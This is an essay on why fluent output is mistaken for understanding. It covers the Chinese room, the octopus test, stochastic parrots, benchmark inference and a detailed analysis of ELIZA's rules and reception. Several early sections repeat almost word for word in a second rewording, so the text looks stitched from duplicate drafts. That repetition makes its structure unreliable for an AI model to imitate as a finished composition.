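# Mistaking fluent language for understanding: how the error arises and how tests can guard against it

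## The inference from good sentences to understanding

Fluency is how grammatical, natural and well organised a text is, regardless of whether it is true or suits the occasion. In people, it is a fair guide to other abilities. Someone who chats easily in Portuguese can usually also follow a Portuguese news bulletin and pass on the gist. Since the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA left some users convinced that it understood them, people have judged computer programs the same way, inferring that a program that converses well must understand language. A given program may understand language, but conversing well does not establish that it does.

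Premise 1: The system produces good language.

Premise 2: A person who produced the same language would understand it.

First conclusion: The system understands language.

Second conclusion: The system will cope with other tasks that call for understanding language.

The first step is to infer ability from output. Premise 2 is hard to deny, but it is about people. It applies to the system only if whatever connects good sentences to understanding in people is also at work in the system, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The second step is to infer ability with language in general from performance on one task. This habit also comes from dealing with people, in whom these abilities usually occur together.

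Either step can fail without the other. In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories, which the philosopher John Searle took as his main example in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program could answer no, although the story never says so, because the group had supplied it with a store of what people know about restaurants. Even if the program understood restaurant stories, that would not show that it understood a story set in a courtroom, for which it would need another store. Conversely, a philosopher could still deny, as Searle did, that a system understood a word, even if it did well at every language task anyone could devise.

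### Language models and how researchers score them

A modern language model learns from text instead of using hand-written knowledge about restaurants. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network predicts hidden pieces of text, which in chatbots are normally the next word or part of a word. The training process adjusts the parameters slightly after each error. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) described networks with billions to trillions of parameters and terabytes of training text. To write, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A network with only this training continues text, which is not always what a user wants, so developers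 train it further to follow instructions and give helpful replies.

Many current products contain more than a model. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the surrounding program code a harness. The harness composes the prompts, calls outside tools such as a web browser, tracks the state of the task and runs the model repeatedly until the task is finished. A good answer from such a product may be due in large part to the tools, so anyone who credits "the system" with an ability ought to say whether they mean the model or the whole product.

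Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Well-known examples are the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) and its successor, SuperGLUE. In some items, the system must judge whether one sentence follows from another; in others, it must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A score means little without a baseline, which is the score of a simple method or of people. Blind guessing scores about 50 per cent on yes/no questions with evenly split answers, so 60 per cent is a poor result there, though it would be a good one on questions with ten options. Mitchell and Krakauer report that PaLM, a Google model since superseded, often equalled or surpassed people on such tasks.

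A benchmark score records performance, which is what a system did on one occasion. Competence is the lasting ability that people infer from that performance. Performance can understate competence, as when a tired speaker garbles a sentence in a language she still knows, or overstate it, as when someone guesses every answer correctly.

Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, gives an example in which Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to the party, and Pauline replies that he forgot his wallet. Asked what Pauline meant, ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of the chatbot, correctly answered that Joe probably brought none. This answer doesn't show which competence produced it. The model may be able to infer what speakers mean beyond their literal words by assuming that answers will be relevant, or it may have only a narrow association between forgotten wallets and things not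 bought. Bonard allows that it may also have been lucky. One reply cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a few dozen varied ones might.

### The Chinese room

The word "understands" in the first conclusion has several senses, and the most demanding is Searle's. He argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states.

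Searle imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing, together with rules in English for matching the symbols of one batch to those of another purely by shape, and for passing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he passes back answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories just as well, but he understands those stories and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

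The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised all of this and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

Searle's first answer is weaker than it looks, because a whole can lack a property that its parts have. For example, a tree is not microscopic, but its cells are. His second answer is that the Chinese-handling part of the man knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", whereas the English-speaking part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. But the two sides disagree about precisely whether a set of rules rich enough to pass for a native speaker contains no more than that. Searle accuses his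 opponents of begging the question, and the charge seems to apply to him as well.

Searle concedes that the answers from the Chinese room are perfect. If his argument works, it blocks the first step, from good sentences to understanding in his sense, but it gives no reason to expect any mistakes in Chinese. People who cite the Chinese room as a reason to expect a chatbot to fail at its next task misread the argument.

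A disagreement about consciousness underlies much of this. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) illustrates it with the philosophers' zombie, a being that differs from a person only in having no conscious experience. People who deny that the zombie understands what it is told make consciousness a condition of understanding, while those who say it does understand have a different concept, with a different research programme. Discussions of AI regularly conflate the two concepts. Masley (2026) uses the second in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, where he holds that today's models understand but doesn't claim that they experience anything.

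### Form, reference and conceptual role

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a different objection in 2020. They argued that meaning requires a connection between words and something outside language. In their view, text supplies only form, the words as they appear on the page, so a system trained only on text has nothing from which to learn that connection.

Bender and Koller used an imagined octopus to argue that training on text alone is limited in principle, however large the model. The octopus eavesdrops on two people on land and learns from their conversation to use words correctly. It may use "coconut" perfectly, but that doesn't help it determine which object is a coconut, because it has never encountered a coconut in connection with the word. More conversation would not help either.

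Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus test assumes what it needs to prove, that reference, the link from a word to an object, determines meaning. Many meaningful words, such as "justice", have no object. People also understand "aphid-sized accordion" and "perpetual motion machine", though no such accordion exists and no such machine can. The meaning of a word for an ordinary thing is also hard to explain by reference alone. Postage stamps could be made of clear glass, be bigger than a house, or exist only as entries in an online account. Nobody has considered all these cases in advance, yet we would recognise each as a stamp because it is something one pays for and attaches to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

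On their account, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the relations to payment, letters and delivery are the essential part of the meaning. Reference is another part, important for some concepts and absent from others.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a learner could pick up such relations from text, because human concepts generated the text, much as one can build a theory of gravity from the motions of the moon, which gravity generated. As evidence, they cite a model trained only on text that recovered key features of how colours relate to one another. They also cite language models that could match their existing structure to the world's after being given a few examples that tied words to the world.

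This dispute is partly about how much the word "meaning" has to cover. Piantadosi and Hill agree that the octopus lacks something, such as the look of a coconut, and compare it to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew water's chemical composition. I think they convincingly refute the step from "no reference" to "no meaning at all". They do not show that any particular model has the right relations between its internal states. They say one has to examine those states to find out, because nobody can determine it from the training data or the design. The octopus is also a less apt comparison than it was in 2020, since van Duijn and colleagues now use "language model" for systems that also process images and tool commands. Whether images supply the connection that Bender and Koller asked for is a further question.

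## The inference from good sentences to understanding

Fluency is how grammatical, natural and well organised a text is, regardless of whether it is true or suits the occasion. In people, it is a fair guide to other abilities. Someone who chats easily in Portuguese can usually also follow a Portuguese news bulletin and summarise it. People have judged computer programs in the same way since the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA convinced some users that it understood them. They infer that a program that converses well must understand language. That may be true of a given program, but good conversation does not establish it.

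Premise 1: The system produces good language.

Premise 2: A person who produced the same language would understand it.

First conclusion: The system understands language.

Second conclusion: The system will cope with other tasks that call for understanding language.

The first step is to infer ability from output. Premise 2 is hard to deny, but it is about people. It applies to the system only if whatever connects good sentences to understanding in people is also present in the system, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The second step is to generalize from one task to language as a whole. This habit also comes from dealing with people, who can usually do other language tasks if they can do one.

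Either step can fail without the other. In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories, which the philosopher John Searle took as his main example in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't say, because the program contained a store of what people know about restaurants. Even if it understood restaurant stories, it wouldn't follow that it understood a story set in a courtroom, for which it would need another store. Conversely, Searle held that a system could do well at every language task anyone could devise without understanding a word.

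### Language models and how researchers score them

A modern language model learns from text, without anyone writing a store of restaurant knowledge into it. The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network predicts a hidden piece of text, which in chatbots is normally the next word or part of a word. After each error, the training process adjusts the parameters slightly. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, described networks with billions to trillions of parameters and terabytes of training text. To produce text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A network with only this training continues text, which is not always what a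 user wants, so developers train it further to follow instructions and give helpful replies.

Many current products combine a model with program code that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call a harness. The harness composes the prompts, calls outside tools such as a web browser, tracks the state of the task and runs the model repeatedly until the task is finished. A good answer from such a product may depend heavily on the tools, so anyone who credits "the system" with an ability should specify whether they mean the model or the whole product.

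To compare systems, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Well-known examples include the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) and its successor, SuperGLUE. For some items, the system must decide whether one sentence follows from another; for others, it must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the score of a simple method or of people. Guessing earns about 50 per cent on yes/no questions whose answers are evenly split, so 60 per cent is a poor result on those questions, though it would be a good one on questions with ten options. Mitchell and Krakauer report that PaLM, a Google model since superseded, often matched or outperformed people on such benchmark tasks.

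A benchmark score records performance, which is what a system did on a particular occasion. Observers treat performance as evidence of competence, a lasting ability, but it can understate or overstate that ability. A tired speaker may garble a sentence even though she still knows English, and someone who is guessing may get full marks.

*Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (Bonard, 2024) describes an exchange in which Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to the party and Pauline replies that he forgot his wallet. Bonard asked ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of the chatbot, what Pauline meant, and it correctly answered that Joe probably brought no beer. The correct answer does not show which competence produced it. The model may be able to work out what speakers mean beyond their literal words by assuming that answers are relevant, or it may have only a much narrower association between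 forgotten wallets and things not bought. Bonard allows that it may also have been lucky. One reply cannot separate these possibilities, though a few dozen varied ones might.

### The Chinese room

The word "understands" in the first conclusion has several senses, and Searle's is among the most demanding. He argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states.

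Searle imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols across batches purely by shape and for passing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he passes back answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories just as well, but he understands those stories and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

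One common objection, the systems reply, holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a whole can lack a property that its parts have. A tree is not microscopic, but its cells are. Searle's second answer is that the part of the man that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", whereas the part that speaks English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. But the two sides disagree about whether a set of rules rich enough to pass for a native speaker contains no more than that, so Searle seems to beg the question,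 as he accuses his opponents of doing.

Searle concedes that the Chinese room's answers are perfect. If his argument works, it blocks the first step of the inference, from good sentences to understanding in his sense, but it gives no reason to expect any mistakes in Chinese. Citing the Chinese room as a reason to think a chatbot will make mistakes on its next task therefore misreads the argument.

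Much of this stems from a disagreement about whether understanding requires consciousness. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) illustrates the disagreement with the philosophers' zombie, a being that differs from a person only in having no conscious experience. Anyone who denies that the zombie understands what people tell it is treating consciousness as a condition of understanding, while anyone who thinks it does understand is using a different concept, which comes with a different research programme. Discussions of AI often confuse the two concepts. Masley (2026) separates them in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, where he holds that today's models understand without claiming that they have conscious experience.

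### Form, reference and conceptual role

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a different objection in 2020. They argued that text gives a learner only form, the words as they appear on the page, while meaning requires a connection between those words and something outside language. In their view, a system trained only on form has nothing from which to learn that connection.

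Bender and Koller illustrated this with an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land and learns from their conversation to use words correctly. It may use "coconut" perfectly, but that skill would not help it tell which object is a coconut, because nothing it has overheard ties the word to a thing. More conversation would not help. Bender and Koller argue that this limit applies in principle to any model trained on text alone, however large.

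Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus test assumes what it is meant to prove, that reference, the link from a word to an object, determines meaning. Many meaningful terms have no object. "Justice" has none, and people easily understand "aphid-sized accordion" and "perpetual motion machine", though the first does not exist and the second cannot. Even a word for an ordinary thing, such as "stamp", is hard to explain by reference. A country could make its postage stamps of clear glass, or larger than a house, or track them entirely online. Nobody has considered all these cases in advance, yet we would recognise each as a stamp because one pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will reach its destination.

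On their account, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the relations to payment, letters and delivery are the essential part of the meaning. Reference is another part, relevant to only some concepts.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a learner could pick up such relations from text because human concepts generated the text, much as gravity generated the motions of the moon from which one can build a theory of gravity. As evidence, they cite a model trained only on text that recovered key features of how colours relate to one another. They also cite language models that, given a few examples tying words to the world, could line up their existing structure with the structure of the world.

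This dispute is partly about how much the word "meaning" covers. Piantadosi and Hill agree that the octopus lacks something, such as the look of a coconut, and compare it to people who do not know that water is H2O. Their examples count against inferring "no meaning at all" from "no reference", but they do not show that any particular model has the right relations. Piantadosi and Hill hold that nobody can determine this from the training data or the design without examining how the model's internal states relate to each other. The octopus is also a less apt comparison than it was in 2020, since van Duijn and colleagues now use "language model" for systems that also process images and tool commands. Whether images supply the connection that Bender and Koller asked for is a separate question.

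### Mental models, and thinner senses

Mitchell and Krakauer tie understanding to concepts, which they describe as internal models of things, situations and oneself that include knowledge of what causes what. In 2022 they judged that language models had mastered grammatical, humanlike prose but still lacked the concepts needed to use language robustly in the world. They left open whether larger models would form such concepts, or whether enormous systems of correlations might serve the same purpose without them. Researchers in natural-language processing were split in a 2022 survey, in which 51 per cent of 480 respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49 per cent disagreed.

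Since then, researchers have looked for such concepts inside the networks. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, which Downes (2026) summarises under the same title, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz find examples of internal features that work like human concepts, internal representations of the state of the world, and a grasp of principles that unify many separate facts. But the models rely on many mechanisms running in parallel, without the human preference for a single overriding principle. The lack of that preference supports Mitchell and Krakauer, who had counted a preference for simple models as a mark of human understanding, but the other findings count against their 2022 verdict.

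Two less demanding senses of understanding don't depend on a system's internal workings. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines a domain by a set of questions, and understanding the domain as being able to answer them satisfactorily. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, treat understanding as an unobservable state that we attribute to other people because it helps us predict their behavior, and they extend this view to machines. A system may therefore understand in one sense but not in another. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point for accounts based on mental models, under which a system without satisfactory internal representations may lack understanding.

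### "Stochastic parrots"

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper largely about the problems with ever larger models, including their energy use and the biases in training text too vast to document. "Stochastic" means governed by probabilities. The paper describes the models as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from their training data "without any reference to meaning" (quoted in Jaeger, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*). In 2021, the phrase combined an account of how models produce text with Bender and Koller's view of what text lacks.

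The popular use of "stochastic parrot" was blunter. According to a report reproduced in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, the term beat "ChatGPT" and "hallucination" at a Word of the Year event, and sceptics use it for programs that cannot understand language and only parrot back plausible text. The public debate described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* was about whether models really understand or just mimic their training data, and Bender argued that they do not understand. But a model could do both. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, it may mimic human text well because it has picked up relations between human concepts.

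Jaeger puts himself firmly at the parrots end and concludes, as Searle did not, that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems. This claim can be tested because it is about what systems can do. Bonard's question about the beer already counts a little against it.

### What tests can settle

Tests are a better guide here than arguments from how a system is designed, because they can address what the system does, under which conditions, and how widely. Bonard discusses one such argument, that people need a large body of prior knowledge to learn a language, that a language model starts with none, and that it therefore cannot communicate. He points out that the premises concern how people learn, and that a model might acquire the same knowledge during training. He proposes listing the mental abilities that human communication requires, finding the experiments that detect them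 in people, and adapting those experiments to the machine.

What a test result shows depends on the questions asked. *Understanding Understanding* concedes that a tester can't ask every question in an interesting domain and so has to sample. If a system fails on one question in a hundred, the chance that it answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A perfect score on 300 questions is therefore decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent in the domain the tester sampled. If all the questions were about restaurants, the calculation doesn't apply to courtrooms, and the second step of the inference requires questions about courtrooms.

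The first step is harder to test, because a system may reach the right answers by a route that no human examinee would take. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that a test that reliably reveals a general ability in people may not do so in a machine with a vast capacity for learning correlations. Designing better tests and looking inside the model can both reduce this problem. Neither will show whether understanding requires consciousness, because the zombie would get the same marks as its conscious twin.

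## How ELIZA worked and why people thought it understood

ELIZA's method is simple enough to carry out with pencil and paper. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the program between 1964 and 1966. He published its method and rules because he wanted people to think less of ELIZA. He expected that anyone who saw how such a program worked would conclude "I could have written that" and stop calling it intelligent (*ELIZA*, Weizenbaum, 1966).

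A user typed a remark in English on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and ELIZA's reply appeared on the same typewriter. ELIZA only applied rules, which it read from a separate file called the script. With a new script, it could hold a different kind of conversation, or one in German or Welsh. The DOCTOR script, which imitated a psychotherapist, made ELIZA famous, and people who talk about ELIZA usually mean the program running this script.

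### From keyword to reply

The program read the remark from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords, which had about fifty entries in the largest script of the time. As it read, it swapped the first and second person, turning "my" into "your" and "you" into "I", so that the user's words would make sense in a reply. It also cut the remark to a single phrase. At a comma or full stop, it dropped everything after the mark if it had already found a keyword, and everything before the mark if it had not.

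Many remarks contain several keywords, so Weizenbaum ranked them. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. If the program used the first one, it might reply "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" or "always" usually have a particular person or event in mind, so he ranked "everybody" above "I", which produces the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". This reply sounds perceptive because Weizenbaum built his observation about how people talk into the script. In DOCTOR, "computer" and "machine" have the highest rank, and one of the replies to them is "Do computers worry you".

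The program then tried the decomposition rules for the winning keyword. A decomposition rule is a pattern that divides a sentence into numbered parts. Weizenbaum explained the idea with a foreigner who hears "It seems that you hate me", understands only "you" and "me", and wants to appear interested. The pattern is

(0 YOU 0 ME)

in which 0 stands for any number of words. A reassembly rule builds the reply from the parts:

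(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

The 3 is a slot for the third part, whatever it contains, so the rule works for "admire" as well as "hate". But it also matches sentences that Weizenbaum did not have in mind, such as "The book you wrote bores me".

| Part of the pattern | Intended kind of sentence | Unintended kind of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any words) | It seems that | The book |
| 2 (YOU) | you | you |
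| 3 (any words) | hate | wrote bores |
| 4 (ME) | me | me |
| Reply | What makes you think I hate you | What makes you think I wrote bores you |

The pattern checks only that "you" comes somewhere before a final "me". It does not check who is doing what to whom, and in the second sentence the book bores the speaker. Weizenbaum mentions a stricter pattern, (0 YOU 1 ME), which allows exactly one word between the two. It would reject the sentence about the book, but also "It seems you hate and love me", which the looser pattern handles well. The DOCTOR script swaps pronouns before matching, so the looser pattern appears there as (0 I 0 YOU), but the replies are the same. NYU Gallatin published a run of an ELIZA program with a similar accident. A user wrote "I am Matthew" and the program replied "Do you believe it is normal to be Matthew?"

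Most decomposition rules had several reassembly rules, which the program used in turn to avoid repeating itself. This rotation explains part of the best-known ELIZA conversation. A young woman writes that she might learn to get along with her mother, and gets a general prompt about her family. Later she writes that her mother takes care of her, and gets a question about who else in the family does. When she writes "My father", the reply is "Your father". When she later writes that her father is afraid of everybody, the reply is a question about what else comes to mind when she thinks of him. The script in the appendix to the 1966 paper lists these four replies in this order, under a single rule for "my" followed by a family word, though a reader may see a therapist moving patiently from the family towards the father.

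Grand Text Auto (2008) identifies remarks without keywords as the program's real difficulty. Weizenbaum handled them with a list of stock remarks that fit almost anywhere, such as "Please go on", and with a memory. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a remark, the program made a second reply from that remark and stored it. When a later remark had no keyword, the program sometimes printed the oldest stored reply. Early in the conversation, the young woman had mentioned that her boyfriend made her come there. When she later typed only "Bullies", the program asked whether that had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. It printed this reply because it was the oldest in store, although it reads like an insight into the boyfriend. Any other remark without a keyword, such as "Bicycles", would have drawn the same reply.

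### Why Weizenbaum chose a psychotherapist

DOCTOR imitates therapists in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who draw patients out largely by reflecting their statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this kind of conversation because a therapist is one of the few speakers who can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient says "I went for a long boat ride" and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, rather than that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum therefore did not have to store any facts about boats in the program.

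He stressed that it is the speaker who makes this assumption, and that it may be false. The speaker also credits the other party with background knowledge, insight and an ability to reason. When the young woman tells DOCTOR that it is like her father in some ways, it replies, "What resemblance do you see". That would be a shrewd question from someone with a theory about fathers, but the script stores it as a reply to any remark in which "like" follows "am", "is", "are" or "was".

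According to Weizenbaum, a speaker who gets a puzzling reply may at first invent a more elaborate excuse for it, and may even think more highly of the other party as a result. This good opinion collapses only when the excuses become too many or contradict each other. Users who treated DOCTOR like a psychiatrist were also, at least at first, following instructions. Weizenbaum reports in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that newcomers were told to imagine a problem, to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, and never to leave that role. When they did leave it, the replies quickly got worse.

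Even users who are not gullible can think ELIZA understands them. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) quotes an interview in which Weizenbaum compared ELIZA to a cocktail party, where people respond suitably to remarks they have not really understood and the conversation continues for quite a while. Shrager argues that people constantly rely on the same process of interpretation in normal conversation and could not manage without it. It misleads ELIZA's users because a conversation partner who says "Tell me about boats" normally knows what a boat is.

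### Three reactions

Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* argues for limits on what people should use computers to do. Its introduction, reprinted in *Computers and People* (1976), describes three reactions to DOCTOR that shocked him.

Some psychiatrists believed the program could grow into an almost fully automatic form of psychotherapy. Weizenbaum quotes the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues, who wrote that the program needed more work before clinical use, but that one computer could eventually handle several hundred patients an hour. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of therapy terminals, like large telephone booths, where a session would cost a few dollars. Weizenbaum objected that nobody can help another person with an emotional problem without sharing in that person's experience of it. In 1967 he had been much milder, writing only that psychotherapy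 was not his field and that technical problems would delay any such use for a very long time.

Colby's argument is better than the book makes it look. McCorduck (2020), in *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, recalls his point that patients in state psychiatric hospitals were lucky to see a therapist once a month, so a program with many faults might still be better than no help. Colby did not have to believe that DOCTOR understood anyone to argue that it might help patients. His enthusiasm, which he put in print himself, is therefore weak evidence that psychiatrists mistook the program's sentences for understanding.

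Users' emotional involvement also startled Weizenbaum. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested a way to examine all of users' conversations with the program, they accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that very short contact with a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

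The incidents don't establish that conclusion. A secretary may not want her employer to read what she types about her private life, whatever she thinks of the machine. The accusation of spying was against Weizenbaum, who had proposed to read the conversations. Both stories suggest that people typed private things into ELIZA, but people also write private things in diaries without believing that a diary understands them.

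Both stories also rest on Weizenbaum's word, and his accounts of the first one differ. In 1967 he wrote that the secretary asked for permission to try the program. In a later recording broadcast by 99% Invisible, he says he asked her to his office, sat her down at the keyboard and looked over her shoulder. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, searched the MIT archives for her and for the young woman in the famous conversation, and at first considered whether either was a composite or an invention. They later became fairly certain of the secretary's name, which makes it likely that she existed but does not confirm what she said.

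Berry and Ciston also found that the famous conversation changed from one version to the next. In a copy from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father and never mentions a mother. The mother appears by 1966, and the text doesn't change after that. They think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations. The published dialogue still illustrates how the rules work, but it is poor evidence of how an actual user behaved.

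At least one person other than Weizenbaum witnessed such a reaction. In 1965 McCorduck watched Andrei Yershov, an eminent Soviet computer scientist, try Colby's version of the program at Stanford. Yershov typed that he was tired from travelling and being away from home. The program replied, "Tell me about your family", and he began to confide his worries about his wife and children. McCorduck described this in a memoir published more than fifty years later, and leaves open whether he was playing. Pruijt (2006), in *Social Interaction with Computers*, describes the published information about ELIZA's effect on users as anecdotal. He doubts one popular story altogether, in which a man mistakes the program for a colleague at another terminal and loses his temper. Controlled experiments on how people judge such programs came much later, and some use ELIZA as a baseline in Turing tests.

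The third reaction, Weizenbaum wrote, was the belief among many people that ELIZA "demonstrated a general solution to the problem of computer understanding of natural language". He thought people generalized from one task to all of ordinary language because most of them have no idea how a computer works and can explain what it does only by comparison with their own thinking. It is impossible to imagine a person who could talk as ELIZA does but say nothing more, so someone who thinks of the program as a kind of person will overestimate it.

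The explanation is convincing, but there is less evidence that many people held the belief. Weizenbaum quotes the psychiatrists at length, but he doesn't name or quote anyone who thought ELIZA demonstrated a general solution. He says that well-educated people were among those who exaggerated, and that they were misreading Terry Winograd's later, much more capable program in the same way. The AI researcher Drew McDermott accused his colleagues of related habits in the same year, but we can't infer from this how many people believed this about ELIZA.

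Pruijt credits the later name "ELIZA effect" to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1995 described people's susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols" assembled by a computer. This definition fits the belief in a general solution. It fits the secretary and Yershov only if they thought the program understood them, which neither story shows. Berry and Ciston also apply the term to the emotional reactions, so it helps to check which of the two a writer means.

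### Context and purpose

Weizenbaum answered the belief in a general solution by arguing that nobody understands language apart from a context. His 1967 paper gives an example from an extended version of DOCTOR, in which some rules prepared the program for what the user was likely to type next. A user gives a reason for something, the program asks whether that is the real reason, and the user types "Maybe". The program treats this as a no and asks for a better reason. A few lines later, the program asks whether a headache has a psychological cause, and the user types "Maybe" again. This time the program treats it as a yes, because only the preceding exchange determines how it interprets the word.

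He then applied the point to people. Everyone interprets a remark in the light of beliefs formed over a lifetime, and no two lives are the same. A speaker would have to share a listener's entire experience to be certain that the listener had understood a remark completely. Weizenbaum concluded that there is "no total understanding and no absolutely reliable test of understanding". But people do understand each other well enough for their purposes, and he thought that a machine's understanding should also be judged by whether it is adequate for a specified purpose.

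By this standard, Weizenbaum was willing to credit some programs with understanding. In a later version of ELIZA that could do calculations, a user entered how to work out the areas of a circle, a sphere and a square, gave the radius of a ball, and asked for the ball's area. The program's first question was whether to treat the ball as a circle, and the user answered no. Its next question was whether to treat it as a sphere, and after the user answered yes, it gave the correct figure. Weizenbaum noted that we feel understood when someone asks relevant questions and finally solves our problem, and wrote that by such criteria his programs had understood what they were told. He preferred this script to DOCTOR because it revealed gaps in its information, whereas DOCTOR hid them to keep the conversation going.

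The calculating script couldn't handle input outside its purpose. Weizenbaum's example is the sentence "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means", which contains five of the script's keywords, including "let", "define" and "call". The script would have replied that it didn't understand, though DOCTOR might have handled the sentence.

In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum restated his conclusion more strongly. He recalled having tried to say that no general solution to the problem of understanding language was possible, and that even people don't have one, since they share contexts only to a limited extent. His 1967 paper had been more cautious about machines, and described a program that understands language in the most general sense as beyond our means "for the present".

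The stronger version of Weizenbaum's claim does not quite answer the people he was criticising. If a general solution means perfect understanding of everything, he is right that even people have none. But someone impressed by ELIZA probably imagined a program that could follow ordinary talk about as widely as a person can, and the limits of human understanding do not show that such a program is impossible. The sentence about the call of the sea is a better answer because it shows that a program could do well in one context and fail in the next. Success in a therapy session was therefore not evidence of a general ability, whether or not such an ability is possible.

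### What Weizenbaum built ELIZA for

Shrager argues that people have misread Weizenbaum's purpose as well as his program. In his view, ELIZA was a platform for research on how people interpret machines, and DOCTOR only demonstrated what the platform could do. He cites the subtitle of the 1966 paper, which calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine, and Weizenbaum's 1962 article, "How to make a computer appear intelligent". In that article Weizenbaum described a simple strategy for a board game and was mainly interested in the illusion of spontaneity the strategy created.

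The 1966 paper does propose such research. Weizenbaum wanted to know how long a script could keep a user believing that a person was typing the replies, and how that belief would change if the experimenter made the program steadily worse. He also asked what people would come to believe about the machine if they knew from the start that they were talking to one. Shrager also cites an unpublished outline from the MIT archive, signed by Weizenbaum, that describes experiments on partial understanding. It starts from the observation that people can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

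Other accounts give ELIZA a technical purpose. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* states that Weizenbaum wanted to demonstrate technical capacity, not to explain human reactions. McCorduck reports the view of Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who knew him, that ELIZA was only a programming experiment. Weizenbaum's own words partly support these accounts. The 1966 paper lists ELIZA's fundamental problems as technical ones, such as finding keywords and choosing transformations, and in 1967 he wrote that much of his motivation came from attempts to program a computer to understand what people say to it. Shrager's documents are good evidence that Weizenbaum intended to study users, but they do not establish that he wrote the program for that purpose.

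Shrager is less convincing about language models. He writes that they are essentially as lost as ELIZA was once a conversation changes direction or refers back to something earlier. But by his own description, a language model uses the whole preceding conversation to produce each word, whereas DOCTOR mostly used the last remark. The comparison was doubtful in 2024 and is wrong about current models.

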